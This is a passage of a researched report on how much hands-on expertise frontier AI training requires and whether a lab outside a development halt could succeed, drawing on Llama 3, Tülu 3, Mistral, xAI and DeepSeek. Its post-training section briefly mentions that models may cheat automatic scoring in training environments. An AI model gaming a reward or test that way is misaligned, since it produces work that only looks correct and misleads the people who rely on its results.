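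Two years later Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and roughly 78 percent of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest, and the cluster did useful work more than 90 percent of the time. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did better with its own recovery system. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a figure of 97 percent over three months on 9,600 chips, despite more than 38,000 detected failures. Within a few years, software was doing much of what OPT's engineers had done by hand at night.

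That program usually belongs to the company. Meta rewrote Nvidia's library for communication between chips and built tools to find a single slow chip among thousands. A breakaway lab's founders would have to write such tools again, starting from public training software such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which Kimi K2's developers used.

Many of the lessons are simple once someone has learned them. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a large run that lost a lot of progress because each restart went back to an old checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. In a run a month later, the engineers saved more often and made the program store its progress before stopping, and they lost much less. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the team training K2, which is unrelated to Kimi K2, had hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips and kept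 four spare machines ready.

New hardware makes some of this experience obsolete. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) summarises a team's problems training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on 60 machines with a recent Nvidia chip. Some standard software did not yet work properly on the chip. When the engineers went from 16 machines to 60, throughput fell by more than a fifth, and they had to reorganise how the machines shared the work. Correcting a mismatch between two number formats made training 13.7 percent faster. Someone with years of experience on older chips would have known how to look for such faults, but not where they were. A lab outside the agreement might face similar problems, because it might have to use whatever chips it could get. Wang thought OpenAI's expertise might be specific to the data centre Microsoft had built for it.

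People can learn the basics from a course. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teaches supercomputer staff who may never have trained a language model how to launch a run, recover from failures and restart automatically. It draws on real runs on the laboratory's own machines. A country with a supercomputing centre therefore already has people who know part of the job. Skill at the largest scale is harder to find. Meta's detailed account covers training on about 16,000 chips, and a run as large as Grok 4's needs many times that number.

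### Noticing that training has gone wrong

Hardware failures are easy to notice because they stop the run. A worse problem is a run that continues but learns badly. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, which should fall steadily. In the OPT-175B run, it repeatedly shot up. Zhang and colleagues got the run to recover by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. The spikes coincided with unusual values in two other measurements, which the team used to choose a safe checkpoint. They also switched to a different optimiser mid-run, but progress stalled and they switched back.

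Public training logbooks let outsiders follow decisions like these. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists several as among the best sources for learning how to handle unstable training. But *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, notes that teams release complete logbooks only "on rare occasions".

SmolLM3's developers tested their choices thoroughly before starting the main run on 384 chips, and still hit four problems in a row:

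- Within hours the run slowed sharply, because the shared storage system was evicting the training data to make room. The team copied the data onto every machine.
- The slowdowns continued. After reproducing them on a single machine, the engineers ruled out faulty hardware. They found that the program that loaded the data was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run, which is why short tests had not shown the problem.
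- With a replacement program the loss became noisier. This reminded the team of a bug from a few years earlier, and they found that they had not shuffled the data finely enough.
- After about a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage, although its loss looked normal. The engineers had split the model across pairs of chips and given both chips the same random starting numbers.

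The last problem took a few lines of code to fix. The team found the cause within a day of noticing the gap, then restarted the run from the beginning.

Knowing how to look for the bug helped the engineers find it. It was in Hugging Face's own code, so no recruit could have brought the answer as a secret. The engineers had saved checkpoints of the earlier model to compare against and had tested nearly everything else, so few possible causes remained. Experience clearly sped up the third diagnosis, because somebody remembered a similar case. A newcomer could learn to compare checkpoints by reading about it, but would probably have taken longer to find the shuffling bug.

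A lab can also reduce its need for this skill by choosing a simpler model. Meta avoided a mixture of experts in Llama 3 to keep training stable, and it reports that the loss rarely jumped and that it didn't need to intervene. A mixture of experts gets more capability from the same compute, and both DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use one, but an inexperienced lab with plenty of chips could accept the simpler, less efficient design.

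### Post-training and the Tülu 3 project

Much of the work in post-training is producing and checking examples. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training. In each round, people compared pairs of answers from different models, rated how strongly they preferred one, and sometimes edited the better one. Meta trained a second model to predict these preferences and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to each question. It also removed unwanted patterns from the data, such as too many emojis and phrases like "I'm sorry". Meta published the method and the number of steps, but not the examples.

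Meta mostly avoided reinforcement learning because it was less stable and harder to scale. Developers have since come to rely on it heavily, so they also need environments, which companies rarely share. An environment is a task with an automatic way of scoring the result, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. Someone has to write a great many of these tasks at the right level of difficulty, with scoring that a model can't satisfy by cheating. Some of that is skilled work, but as with data labelling, a newcomer could hire people for much of it.

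Tülu 3 is a rare chance to compare the effort of developing a post-training method with the effort of repeating it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, developed it by post-training Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models, and published the result in November 2024. Nathan Lambert, one of the developers, describes the project in *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. More than 20 people, mostly researchers, worked on it from mid-July to 21 November. They evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, including some intermediate and competing models, and used between 100 and 600 chips at a time. At least 80 percent of the experiments used the smallest model, which has 8 billion weights, and each of those runs took less than a day. Only a handful used the largest, which has 405 billion.

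Lambert estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the method now that it exists. He thinks pushing the frontier generally takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Most of the 1,000 checkpoints were attempts to find out what worked, so a follower who already knows can skip nearly all of them. A few engineers could not learn the method from documents if it depended on judgement that its developers could not write down. This suggests that most of the effort went into discovery and that most of the result can be written down.

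This is one insider's estimate, and he doesn't report that anyone has tested it. The two to four engineers would also start from weights that Meta had already paid to train, and they would get a model about as good as Tülu 3. They couldn't produce the next method. Lambert says his team tested against about ten evaluations, whereas frontier labs have hundreds, and that nobody has established good practice for that many. Closed companies don't publish their methods, so followers can rarely get such good instructions for the best current models. Someone who leaves one of those companies may remember the outcome of a similar search, which is probably the most valuable thing one person could bring.

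### Evaluation and the final decision

A lab has to know whether a change made the model better. Public tests are free, but they can mislead. Hugging Face's team found that one test of how well models handle long documents gave different results for training runs that differed only in their random starting numbers. Zhang and colleagues ran one test on GPT-3 through OpenAI's service and could not reproduce its published score, probably because the two groups had set up the test differently. Companies keep their own tests private, partly so that the answers don't end up in anyone's training data.

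Staff can also fool themselves about how good their model is. At Meta, a separate team collected Llama 3's pre-training data and had strong incentives to keep common test questions out of it. Only a few researchers who did not work on developing the model could run or see the human evaluations. These rules are simple, but a lab has to follow them even when a launch date is close and the scores are disappointing.

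Somebody has to decide what goes into the final training run. According to Lambert, a lab does only a few large pre-training runs a year, and every team wants its improvement in the next one. A lab can easily add people to collect data or write evaluations, but he thinks it can't usefully add people to the group that makes the final choices on data and architecture. Hugging Face recommends testing one change at a time, keeping it only if it helps, setting a deadline and then starting the run. This works if there is enough compute to test everything. Otherwise, leaders have to bet on changes that experiments only partly support, in what researchers call "yolo runs". Lambert calls managing these runs well a coveted skill. None of these accounts explains how to do it, and it is probably the skill behind David Luan's figure of fewer than 150 people.

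### Organisation as know-how

Meta's Llama team wrote that organisational decisions such as separating the data collectors from the developers were "pivotal", and that technical papers rarely discuss them. Lambert thinks a well-staffed lab can do a lot of good small-scale research and still fail to produce a leading model, because it can't "put it together". A lab's final product is a single model, so improvements from different teams have to work together in the same training run, and someone has to leave out the ones that don't.

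In Lambert's account, this goes wrong mostly because of internal politics. Large teams protect their territory, and managers include someone's work because they feel that person deserves to contribute. Senior directors insist on technical choices that the experiments don't support, although he concedes this sometimes works. Labs also try to release too many models at once, or base every decision on one evaluation. Lambert recommends keeping the core team small, preferably in one room, and splitting off only work that doesn't depend on the rest. He bases his account on his own project and off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier labs, so readers can't check much of it.

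Meta is some evidence for his view. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* had described what made its organisation work, and the company had far more money and chips than most rivals. Yet its next major model, Llama 4, got a poor reception in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025) reports that some Meta researchers removed the project from their online profiles, and that Meta planned to invest around $70 billion in AI that year. Lambert thought Meta was still looking for the right culture. Bad technical bets could also explain the failure, and an outsider can't easily distinguish those from bad management.

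If organisation matters this much, a government that recruited individuals from several companies would have to build a team out of people with different working habits, and documents could not solve that problem. It might also be tempted to treat the lab as a prestige project with fixed launch dates, which invites the kind of orders from above that Lambert warns against.

### Tribal knowledge or careful engineering?

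The Wall Street Journal story quotes an unnamed person who said the very best researchers have "tribal knowledge", which the reporters call almost impossible to replicate. Meta was offering a few people pay packages of $100 million in a hiring war at the time, so many of those involved gained from the idea that these researchers were irreplaceable.

According to the same story, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic worked on separate floors with restricted access, often with the blinds drawn. Safe Superintelligence asked job candidates to leave their phones in a container that blocks signals. Nobody can learn a skill by looking through a window, so these measures suggest that a good part of what the companies value is ideas that an outsider could understand quickly.

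Wang told Schneider and Hauser that such ideas leak out through parties in San Francisco, old university friends and people changing jobs. He said companies often can't stop this, because California lets staff move to a competitor and take what they have learned with them. A researcher who emigrated to a country outside the agreement would lose those conversations, and their knowledge would slowly go out of date.

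Other practitioners describe more ordinary work. Lambert calls tracking recent developments, running small experiments and curating data the "bread and butter" of solid engineers, and says that most of the hours probably go into data. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough compute could probably pre-train a model like Llama 3 today. That estimate excludes post-training, images and other languages, and Hugging Face doesn't specify the model's size, though Llama 3 models range from 8 billion to 405 billion weights. The people who made the estimate had also trained several earlier models.

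*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that technical job advertisements asked for an average of 5.5 years' experience at leading American labs and 1.6 years at Chinese labs. The Chinese average rose to 3.4 when only advertisements that gave a number were counted. Part of the gap comes from Chinese government pressure to hire new graduates. The Chinese labs are only some months behind the American ones, so inexperienced people can evidently become useful quickly. But those graduates join teams that have already trained several models, and a new lab would have nobody to teach its graduates.

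Hugging Face describes model training as "learning-by-doing" and says a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. A group with no veterans could therefore build much of the skill in a year or two by training small models, if it had chips to spare for runs meant mainly to teach its staff.

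## How many experienced people have new labs needed?

No frontier lab has published how many of its staff are essential, and the labs may not know. A lab's total headcount gives a very loose upper limit. Companies founded by former staff are better evidence, because outsiders can see roughly how many experienced people each one started with and what it then built.

### Why headcounts mislead

Anthropic has 5,300 employees. *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (IANS, 2026) reports that it had fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024. By then it had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many programmers preferred to anything from OpenAI or Google. So more than 4,000 of its current employees weren't needed to reach the frontier, although some of them may be needed to stay there. Anthropic was smaller still when it released its first Claude model in March 2023. Pasricha, in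 *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from the technology publication The Information, reports that it grew from 85 people to 300 in one year, probably 2023.

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times story cited in Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026). Recent totals for Google DeepMind are harder to find. Market research companies estimate that it had 6,000 to 7,000 people in 2025, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200 for the London office alone. Epoch AI warns that these totals aren't directly comparable, since many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind. Companies also differ in how much work they outsource.

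The companies' careers pages give some idea of what all these people do. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the jobs advertised in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Selling the products and helping customers use them made up 31 and 28 percent. If the whole staff had the same mix, Anthropic would employ about 640 researchers and OpenAI about 315. The real numbers are probably higher, because the sales share of openings was only 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. These estimates are also rough because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none.

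"Researcher" is the wrong category for counting the experienced people a new lab needs. It probably leaves out many of the engineers who keep training runs going, and it includes people who study safety or try ideas that never go into a released model.

Author lists are a closer measure, since developers often credit everyone who worked on a model. But the customs for crediting people vary widely. Meta credited 14 people on its first LLaMA paper in February 2023 and more than 500 on the Llama 3 paper seventeen months later. Google credited more than 3,000 on Gemini 2.5 in 2025. The work also grew over those years, with larger training runs, more languages, images and much more post-training, but not by two hundred times, as the length of the author lists did.

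The Llama 3 paper lists people as core contributors if they worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project, and as contributors if they worked on it for at least a fifth. Roughly 200 people were core contributors. Because the rule measures time rather than influence, it would include someone who spent the whole project cleaning Portuguese text but might exclude a director who settled the architecture in a few meetings. The core team a new lab would need must be much smaller than 200.

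Lists can also be too short, so a new lab that hired only the people named would have no one to do some of the work. The 14 names on the LLaMA paper leave out the people who ran Meta's clusters and wrote the software the team inherited. OpenAI credited 31 people on GPT-3 in 2020, but Microsoft had built the machine used to train the model. Few lists include the contractors who write and grade examples for post-training.

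A large staff doesn't guarantee a good model either. The Chinese business article *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026) reports that Google missed its release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro in both June and July 2026. It attributes the delays to rivalry between DeepMind and other parts of Google, especially the cloud business, over products and resources. Google presumably had more people with experience than any breakaway lab has had, so the delays support Lambert's view that labs with plenty of talent often fail to combine the pieces of a good model.

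### What small groups of veterans have built

A veteran here is someone who helped train a model that was among the best of its time. Anthropic started with an exceptional group of them. Its seven co-founders, as counted in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came from OpenAI in early 2021, and several colleagues followed. Tom Brown had been the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the study that showed that a language model's errors fall predictably as it grows.

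Within a year of its founding, Anthropic had trained a research model with 52 billion weights. It had a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, when it launched on the same day as OpenAI's stronger GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, which matched or beat GPT-4 on most public tests, came out in March 2024. A dozen or so of the most experienced people in the field therefore needed about three years to catch up with the company they had left. Part of the delay was deliberate, and part was probably due to a shortage of chips. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in 2023 at $433 million, about as much as it spent every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

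Mistral, in Paris, worked faster but had an easier target. Its three founders left Google DeepMind and Meta in the spring of 2023 and released Mistral 7B in late September. The model has less than a fiftieth as many weights as the largest Llama 3. Mistral said that it had spent three months assembling the team, rebuilding the training software and designing a data pipeline from scratch. In December it released Mixtral, a mixture of experts that performed about as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

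Mistral's paper on its first model has 18 authors, six of whom had experience of large training runs at a leading company. Four of the six had co-written the first LLaMA paper, which had 14 authors. The other two, including the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had co-written DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which worked out how much training data suits a model of a given size. Three more had worked on BLOOM, an open model that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer. The remaining nine were new to the work or had done something close to it.

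Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers and engineers, most of them from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft. They announced Grok-1 in November and said it had taken four months to develop. It was slightly better than GPT-3.5 and clearly worse than GPT-4. Reka, a smaller company whose founders came mostly from Google, DeepMind and Meta, released Reka Core in April 2024, which came close to GPT-4 on several tests. Yi Tay, one of the founders, said twenty people had built it with thousands of H100 chips.

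Tay's description of the work gives some evidence of how well experience transfers between labs. He had trained large models at Google, using its own chips and software. At Reka he had to rent clusters from several providers, and he was surprised by how much their reliability varied. He also found the publicly available training software worse than Google's. His judgement about which experiments to run still applied, but much of his practical knowledge of the machines did not, and he learned the new ones on the job within months.

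A lab can do well technically and still disappear if it has too few customers to pay for its next model, as happened to Inflection. Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, both from DeepMind, founded it in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman, and it raised $1.3 billion in mid-2023. Its second model, trained on 5,000 H100s, was among the best in the world that November, though behind GPT-4. In March 2024 Inflection said that an improved version came within a few percent of GPT-4. Twelve days later Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the roughly 70 staff, and paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to the models.

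| Lab and founding year | Veterans at the start | First notable model | Staff and chips by then | Distance from the frontier then | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | Seven founders and several colleagues from OpenAI | Claude, after 26 months | 85 to 300 staff; chips undisclosed | Behind GPT-4, launched the same day | One of the three leaders |
| Inflection, 2022 | Two founders from DeepMind, plus early hires | Inflection-2, after 20 months | Up to 70 staff; 5,000 H100s | Below GPT-4, eight months after its launch | Microsoft hired most of the staff in 2024 |
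| Mistral, 2023 | About six, from Meta and DeepMind | Mixtral, after 8 months | About 25 staff; rented chips, number undisclosed | About a year | Outside the leading group |
| xAI, 2023 | Most of eleven technical founders | Grok-1, after 8 months | Undisclosed | About a year | Part of SpaceX; behind the three leaders |
| Reka, public since 2023 | Founders from Google, DeepMind and Meta | Reka Core, 10 months after going public | About 20 staff; thousands of H100s | Close to GPT-4, a year after its launch | Outside the leading group |
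| Reflection AI, 2024 | Two founders from DeepMind | No large model in its first year and a half | About 60 staff in late 2025 | No model to compare | Outside the leading group |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Two of three founders from OpenAI | None in its first year and a half | About 20 staff in 2025 | No model to compare | Outside the leading group |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | About 20 of its first 30 staff from OpenAI | No large model in its first ten months | About 30 staff at launch | No model to compare | Outside the leading group |

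The months in the table run from a company's founding, or for Reka from its public launch, to a release. They therefore include fundraising, hiring and any time the company spent deciding whether to publish.

The newer labs make this question harder to answer, because they started with more money than Mistral or Reka and had less to show for it early on. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $3 billion within a year. It says it will not sell products until it has built a safe superintelligence, so outsiders can't infer from the lack of a public model whether it could make one. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion. Its first product, released in October 2025, was a service for post-training other developers' open-weight models. Within a year of the company's launch, several founders had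 left for Meta and OpenAI.

FutureSearch, an AI forecasting service, has tried to count the senior veterans at some of these companies. It finds two at Safe Superintelligence and between five and nine at Thinking Machines. At Reflection AI, which has grown to roughly 320 people, it confirms little more than the two founders. The write-ups are machine-generated, and they count only people with documented senior titles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. That would exclude most of Mistral's veterans, who came from Meta. Still, the Reflection figure suggests that a lab can hire hundreds of people much more easily than it can hire ten veterans.

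The most senior group so far left Google in the summer of 2026. *Google's AI leadership shake-up puts Gemini execution and research retention under pressure* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Jeff Dean resigned after 27 years. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean and Ghemawat designed much of the software that Google runs on and could probably rebuild a training system anywhere. They still chose to start with Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a founding investor and its cloud business as their compute supplier.

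### Meta buys a team

Meta is the best example of adding veterans to a lab that already had nearly everything else. After Llama 4's poor reception in April 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg set out to hire new leaders. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and put its head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. By August Meta had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google.

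The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said it had rebuilt its training software from scratch in nine months. Muse Spark was a large improvement on Llama 4, but it scored a little below the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on broad tests. Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at programming and long autonomous tasks.

Before the hiring, Meta already had plenty of chips and hundreds of people who had trained large models. The group in charge changed most, so the improvement is some evidence that a few dozen veterans of stronger labs can help a well-equipped organisation a great deal. But Meta also bought more chips, replaced managers and dropped old plans, which makes the effect of the hiring hard to isolate. Llama 4 may also have been an unusually bad result that the old team would have recovered from without help.

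Keeping the new people was also difficult. At least two went back to OpenAI within weeks. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes a prominent researcher who had held a leading role in the new division. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 publicly reported moves between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines from January 2025 to August 2026. The true number must be far higher, since Meta's hiring in one summer would account for all 33.

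Veterans who can move back and forth like this also keep their knowledge current. Meta could replace the people it lost, but members of an outlawed lab probably couldn't return to their old employers, and new colleagues would rarely arrive from the leading companies.

### Would it work offshore?

Mistral built a competitive model with about six veterans, the smallest such group documented by name. Reka's group may have been about as small. Mistral's model was competitive in that it matched a product that was already a year old, and it was much smaller than the largest model of its day.

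The six also had a lot of help. Investors led by the American firm Lightspeed gave them €105 million within weeks of the company's founding. They rented chips from CoreWeave, an American cloud provider, and had time on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. They knew the LLaMA recipe because four of them had helped write it and Meta had published it. About a dozen other capable engineers joined in the first few months.

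Of the breakaway labs, Mistral comes closest to having started abroad, but Paris already had experienced people because Meta and Google had opened research laboratories there years before. Mistral's founders could hire former colleagues in the same city. London is similar. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, has founded Ineffable Intelligence there, and by FutureSearch's count the company has four or five senior veterans on its staff. A country outside the agreement would probably have no such local pool, and would have to persuade people to emigrate as well as resign.

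The United Arab Emirates is a closer example of a host government recruiting a few foreigners. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released a family of open-weight models called Falcon. Several of the main developers came from LightOn, a small AI company in France. The institute trained the largest model, which has 180 billion weights, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Falcon models briefly led the public rankings of open-weight models.

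None of Falcon's developers is publicly known to have come from OpenAI or DeepMind. They had read the literature closely and had some experience of training at smaller scale, and a government paid for their chips. Their largest model beat GPT-3.5 on some tests but fell well short of GPT-4, which was trained with perhaps five times as much compute. Some of the French developers soon left to found a company in Paris. The Emirates' later model, K2-Think, builds on Alibaba's Qwen, so the early success with foreign talent did not lead to a lasting place near the frontier.

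Failures are much harder to find than successes, which makes the successful cases look more typical than they are. Some failures are known because the founders were famous. David Luan, whose estimate of fewer than 150 trustworthy people appeared earlier, founded Adept in 2022 with two of the researchers who introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Adept raised over $400 million but never released a leading general model, and Amazon hired Luan and most of the staff in 2024. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, announced about $500 million of funding in 2023, mostly from German companies, and stopped competing on large language models the next year. It had no comparable group of veterans, which fits the idea that experienced people matter, but its chief executive blamed the economics. Other groups must have run out of money before anybody wrote about them.

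It is also hard to separate the value of veterans' knowledge from the value of their reputation. Investors gave Mistral €105 million before it had a product because of who the founders were. Cloud companies gave the same kind of people scarce chips on good terms, and able young engineers wanted to work with them. If much of a veteran's value to a start-up is in attracting money, a state that already has money and chips needs fewer famous people than the table suggests. It would still need someone who knows how to run the training, but that could be an engineer unknown to investors. The evidence can't show that veterans were necessary at all, and DeepSeek, which hired mostly recent graduates, is a good reason to doubt that they were.

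Salaries would be a small part of a government's costs. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports £258 million for an average of 110 staff, mostly in pay and share awards. At that rate, twenty people would cost about £46 million a year, less than Mistral raised in its first weeks. But ordinary pay might not attract the people with the longest experience. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that 600 early Anthropic employees now hold shares worth more than $100 million each. An agreement that halted frontier development would presumably destroy much of that wealth. Some of them might then be more willing to move, while others would have sold enough shares never to need another job.

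Income is a more serious difference. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised when it filed to go public. A company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute can only have that much left if customers are paying most of its bills. Inflection lacked such customers and gave up despite having a good model and a capable team. An outlawed lab would struggle to sell to anyone in a member country, so it would depend on a government or a very rich backer for as long as it ran.

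The frontier has advanced a lot since 2023. xAI's founders built Grok-1 in eight months, but the company didn't catch up with the leading labs until Grok 3 in February 2025, almost two years after it was founded. By then it had built its own data centre in Memphis with 100,000 H100s and hired hundreds more people. Half of the twelve founders had left by early 2026, and the company kept releasing models. The experienced founders seem to have mattered most in the first months, when xAI had no software, no data pipeline and nobody else who had done the work before. After that, its progress depended on a very large number of chips and on people the founders had trained.

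An outside lab would have more time during a halt than these companies had. Mistral was chasing rivals who released a better model every few months, while a lab working during a halt could spend three years on what Mistral did in eight months and learn from its own failed runs. But it would be trying to match the best model at the time of the halt, and there is no recorded example of a small team with half a dozen veterans reaching that level without tens of thousands of chips.

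## What do DeepSeek and other Chinese labs show?

When DeepSeek started in 2023, it had money, chips and bright graduates, but hardly anyone who had helped train a frontier model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had studied engineering at Zhejiang University and made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to choose its trades. Within two years DeepSeek was only months behind the best American labs. If it did this without veterans, a government outside the agreement might do so too, and stopping experienced researchers from emigrating would achieve much less than MIRI hopes.

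### From a hedge fund to V4

Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips as early as 2021, according to Mok's early 2025 essay, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. High-Flyer acquired 10,000 A100s, one of the best training chips of the time, before American export rules cut off the supply to China. Tan adds in *DeepSeek's Secret to Success* that the fund moved into AI research after Chinese regulators cracked down on speculative trading in 2021, and that all of DeepSeek's money came from the fund's research budget. DeepSeek therefore had no outside investors and no urgent need for customers. An outlawed lab funded by a rich government would be in a similar position.

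DeepSeek's engineers also started with some experience. High-Flyer had trained its trading models on large clusters for years, so some of its staff already knew how to keep thousands of chips working. This made DeepSeek a little like Samsung, which had a big chip business before it hired anyone from TSMC.

DeepSeek has published a paper on each of its main models. The comparisons in the last column are its own.

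| Model | Date | Weights (number active for each token) | Pre-training data | People credited | DeepSeek's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 67 billion (all) | 2 trillion tokens | 86 | Better than GPT-3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion (21 billion) | 8.1 trillion tokens | 156 | Among the best open models |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion tokens | 197 | Comparable to leading closed models |
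| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Same as V3 | Extra post-training of V3 | About 200 | Comparable to OpenAI's o1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion tokens | About 320 | 3 to 6 months behind the best |

The first model was better than GPT-3.5, which was then more than a year old. A year later, R1 matched OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, about four months after OpenAI previewed it. Between the two, the same group trained three large models, counting a version of V2 for programming. That is close to one model a quarter, the pace at which Hugging Face's team thinks a lab improves fastest.

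By the end of 2024 the practice seemed to have paid off. DeepSeek reported that V3's training run had no unrecoverable jumps in loss and that the engineers never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Meta's OPT team had to do that repeatedly in 2022 with a much smaller model. V4 was more difficult. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the engineers describe two techniques that kept training stable, but admit that they don't really understand why either one works. They also kept many older tricks because these had worked before, which made the design complicated. The people who built the first TEA lasers could likewise make a laser work without knowing which details mattered. But DeepSeek published its two techniques, so another lab can copy them without understanding them either.

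### What six million dollars paid for

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Many people took this as the cost of building a frontier model from scratch, and Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value on 27 January 2025.

The figure was for the final run only. DeepSeek's engineers said in the same paper that it excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the later training that turned V3 into R1. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs at other companies took between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of research and development compute. As a rough estimate, if V3's final run took a similar share, DeepSeek's research and development compute would have cost about $25 million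 to $58 million at the same rent. DeepSeek trained several other models around that time, so the range may be too low for the company as a whole.

Mok also passes on a much larger estimate, from unnamed experts, that the investment in chips could have exceeded $1 billion. That is the price of hardware the company could use for years, so it isn't comparable with the rent for one training run. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of three types. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek and who wants tighter export controls, used that figure to argue that some of the chips were probably smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the export rules.

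If the estimate of 50,000 chips is about right, V3's final run used roughly 4 percent of them for two months, leaving the rest available for experiments, training other models and answering users' questions. A host government that budgeted for only the 2,048 chips reported in the V3 paper would therefore get a lab that could repeat V3's recipe if it already had it, but couldn't have developed it. Tan reports that DeepSeek attracted staff partly by promising compute to whoever had the best idea, regardless of seniority. Its young researchers could make up for some of their inexperience by running experiments.

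### How far behind is V4?

DeepSeek estimates that V4 is three to six months behind the best closed models. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the larger version in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

The two disagree mainly because they used different tests. DeepSeek chose the tests in its own report. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two sets of tasks that the public can't see. To combine the results it borrowed a method from exam grading, which treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

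p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving any given task. V4 got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on the same task were about twelve times better.

The gap depended heavily on the kind of task. On three mathematics contests with public questions, V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The private test is better evidence, since labs can train towards public ones. CAISI, as a US government office, might be pleased to find a large American lead, but it also published the results on which V4 did well, and found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of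 seven tests. Eight months seems the safer estimate of the gap on difficult new tasks, though Epoch AI's estimate of about four months for open-weight models generally is closer to DeepSeek's.

CAISI also finds that the American lead over China has been roughly eight months for some time. DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors have therefore followed closely without catching up. This is weaker evidence about know-how than overtaking would be, because a follower knows what is possible and can often guess how the leader did it.

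### Who DeepSeek's people are

The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, has twice tried to find out where DeepSeek's staff came from. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) collected the 223 names on the company's first five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that links researchers to their publications and the institutions named on them. They found profiles for 211 people and could reconstruct where 201 had studied or worked. About 55 percent of those 201 (111 people) had only been at Chinese institutions, and another 49 had spent time at an American one. Zegart and Johnston call the 31 people who were on all five papers the Key Team.

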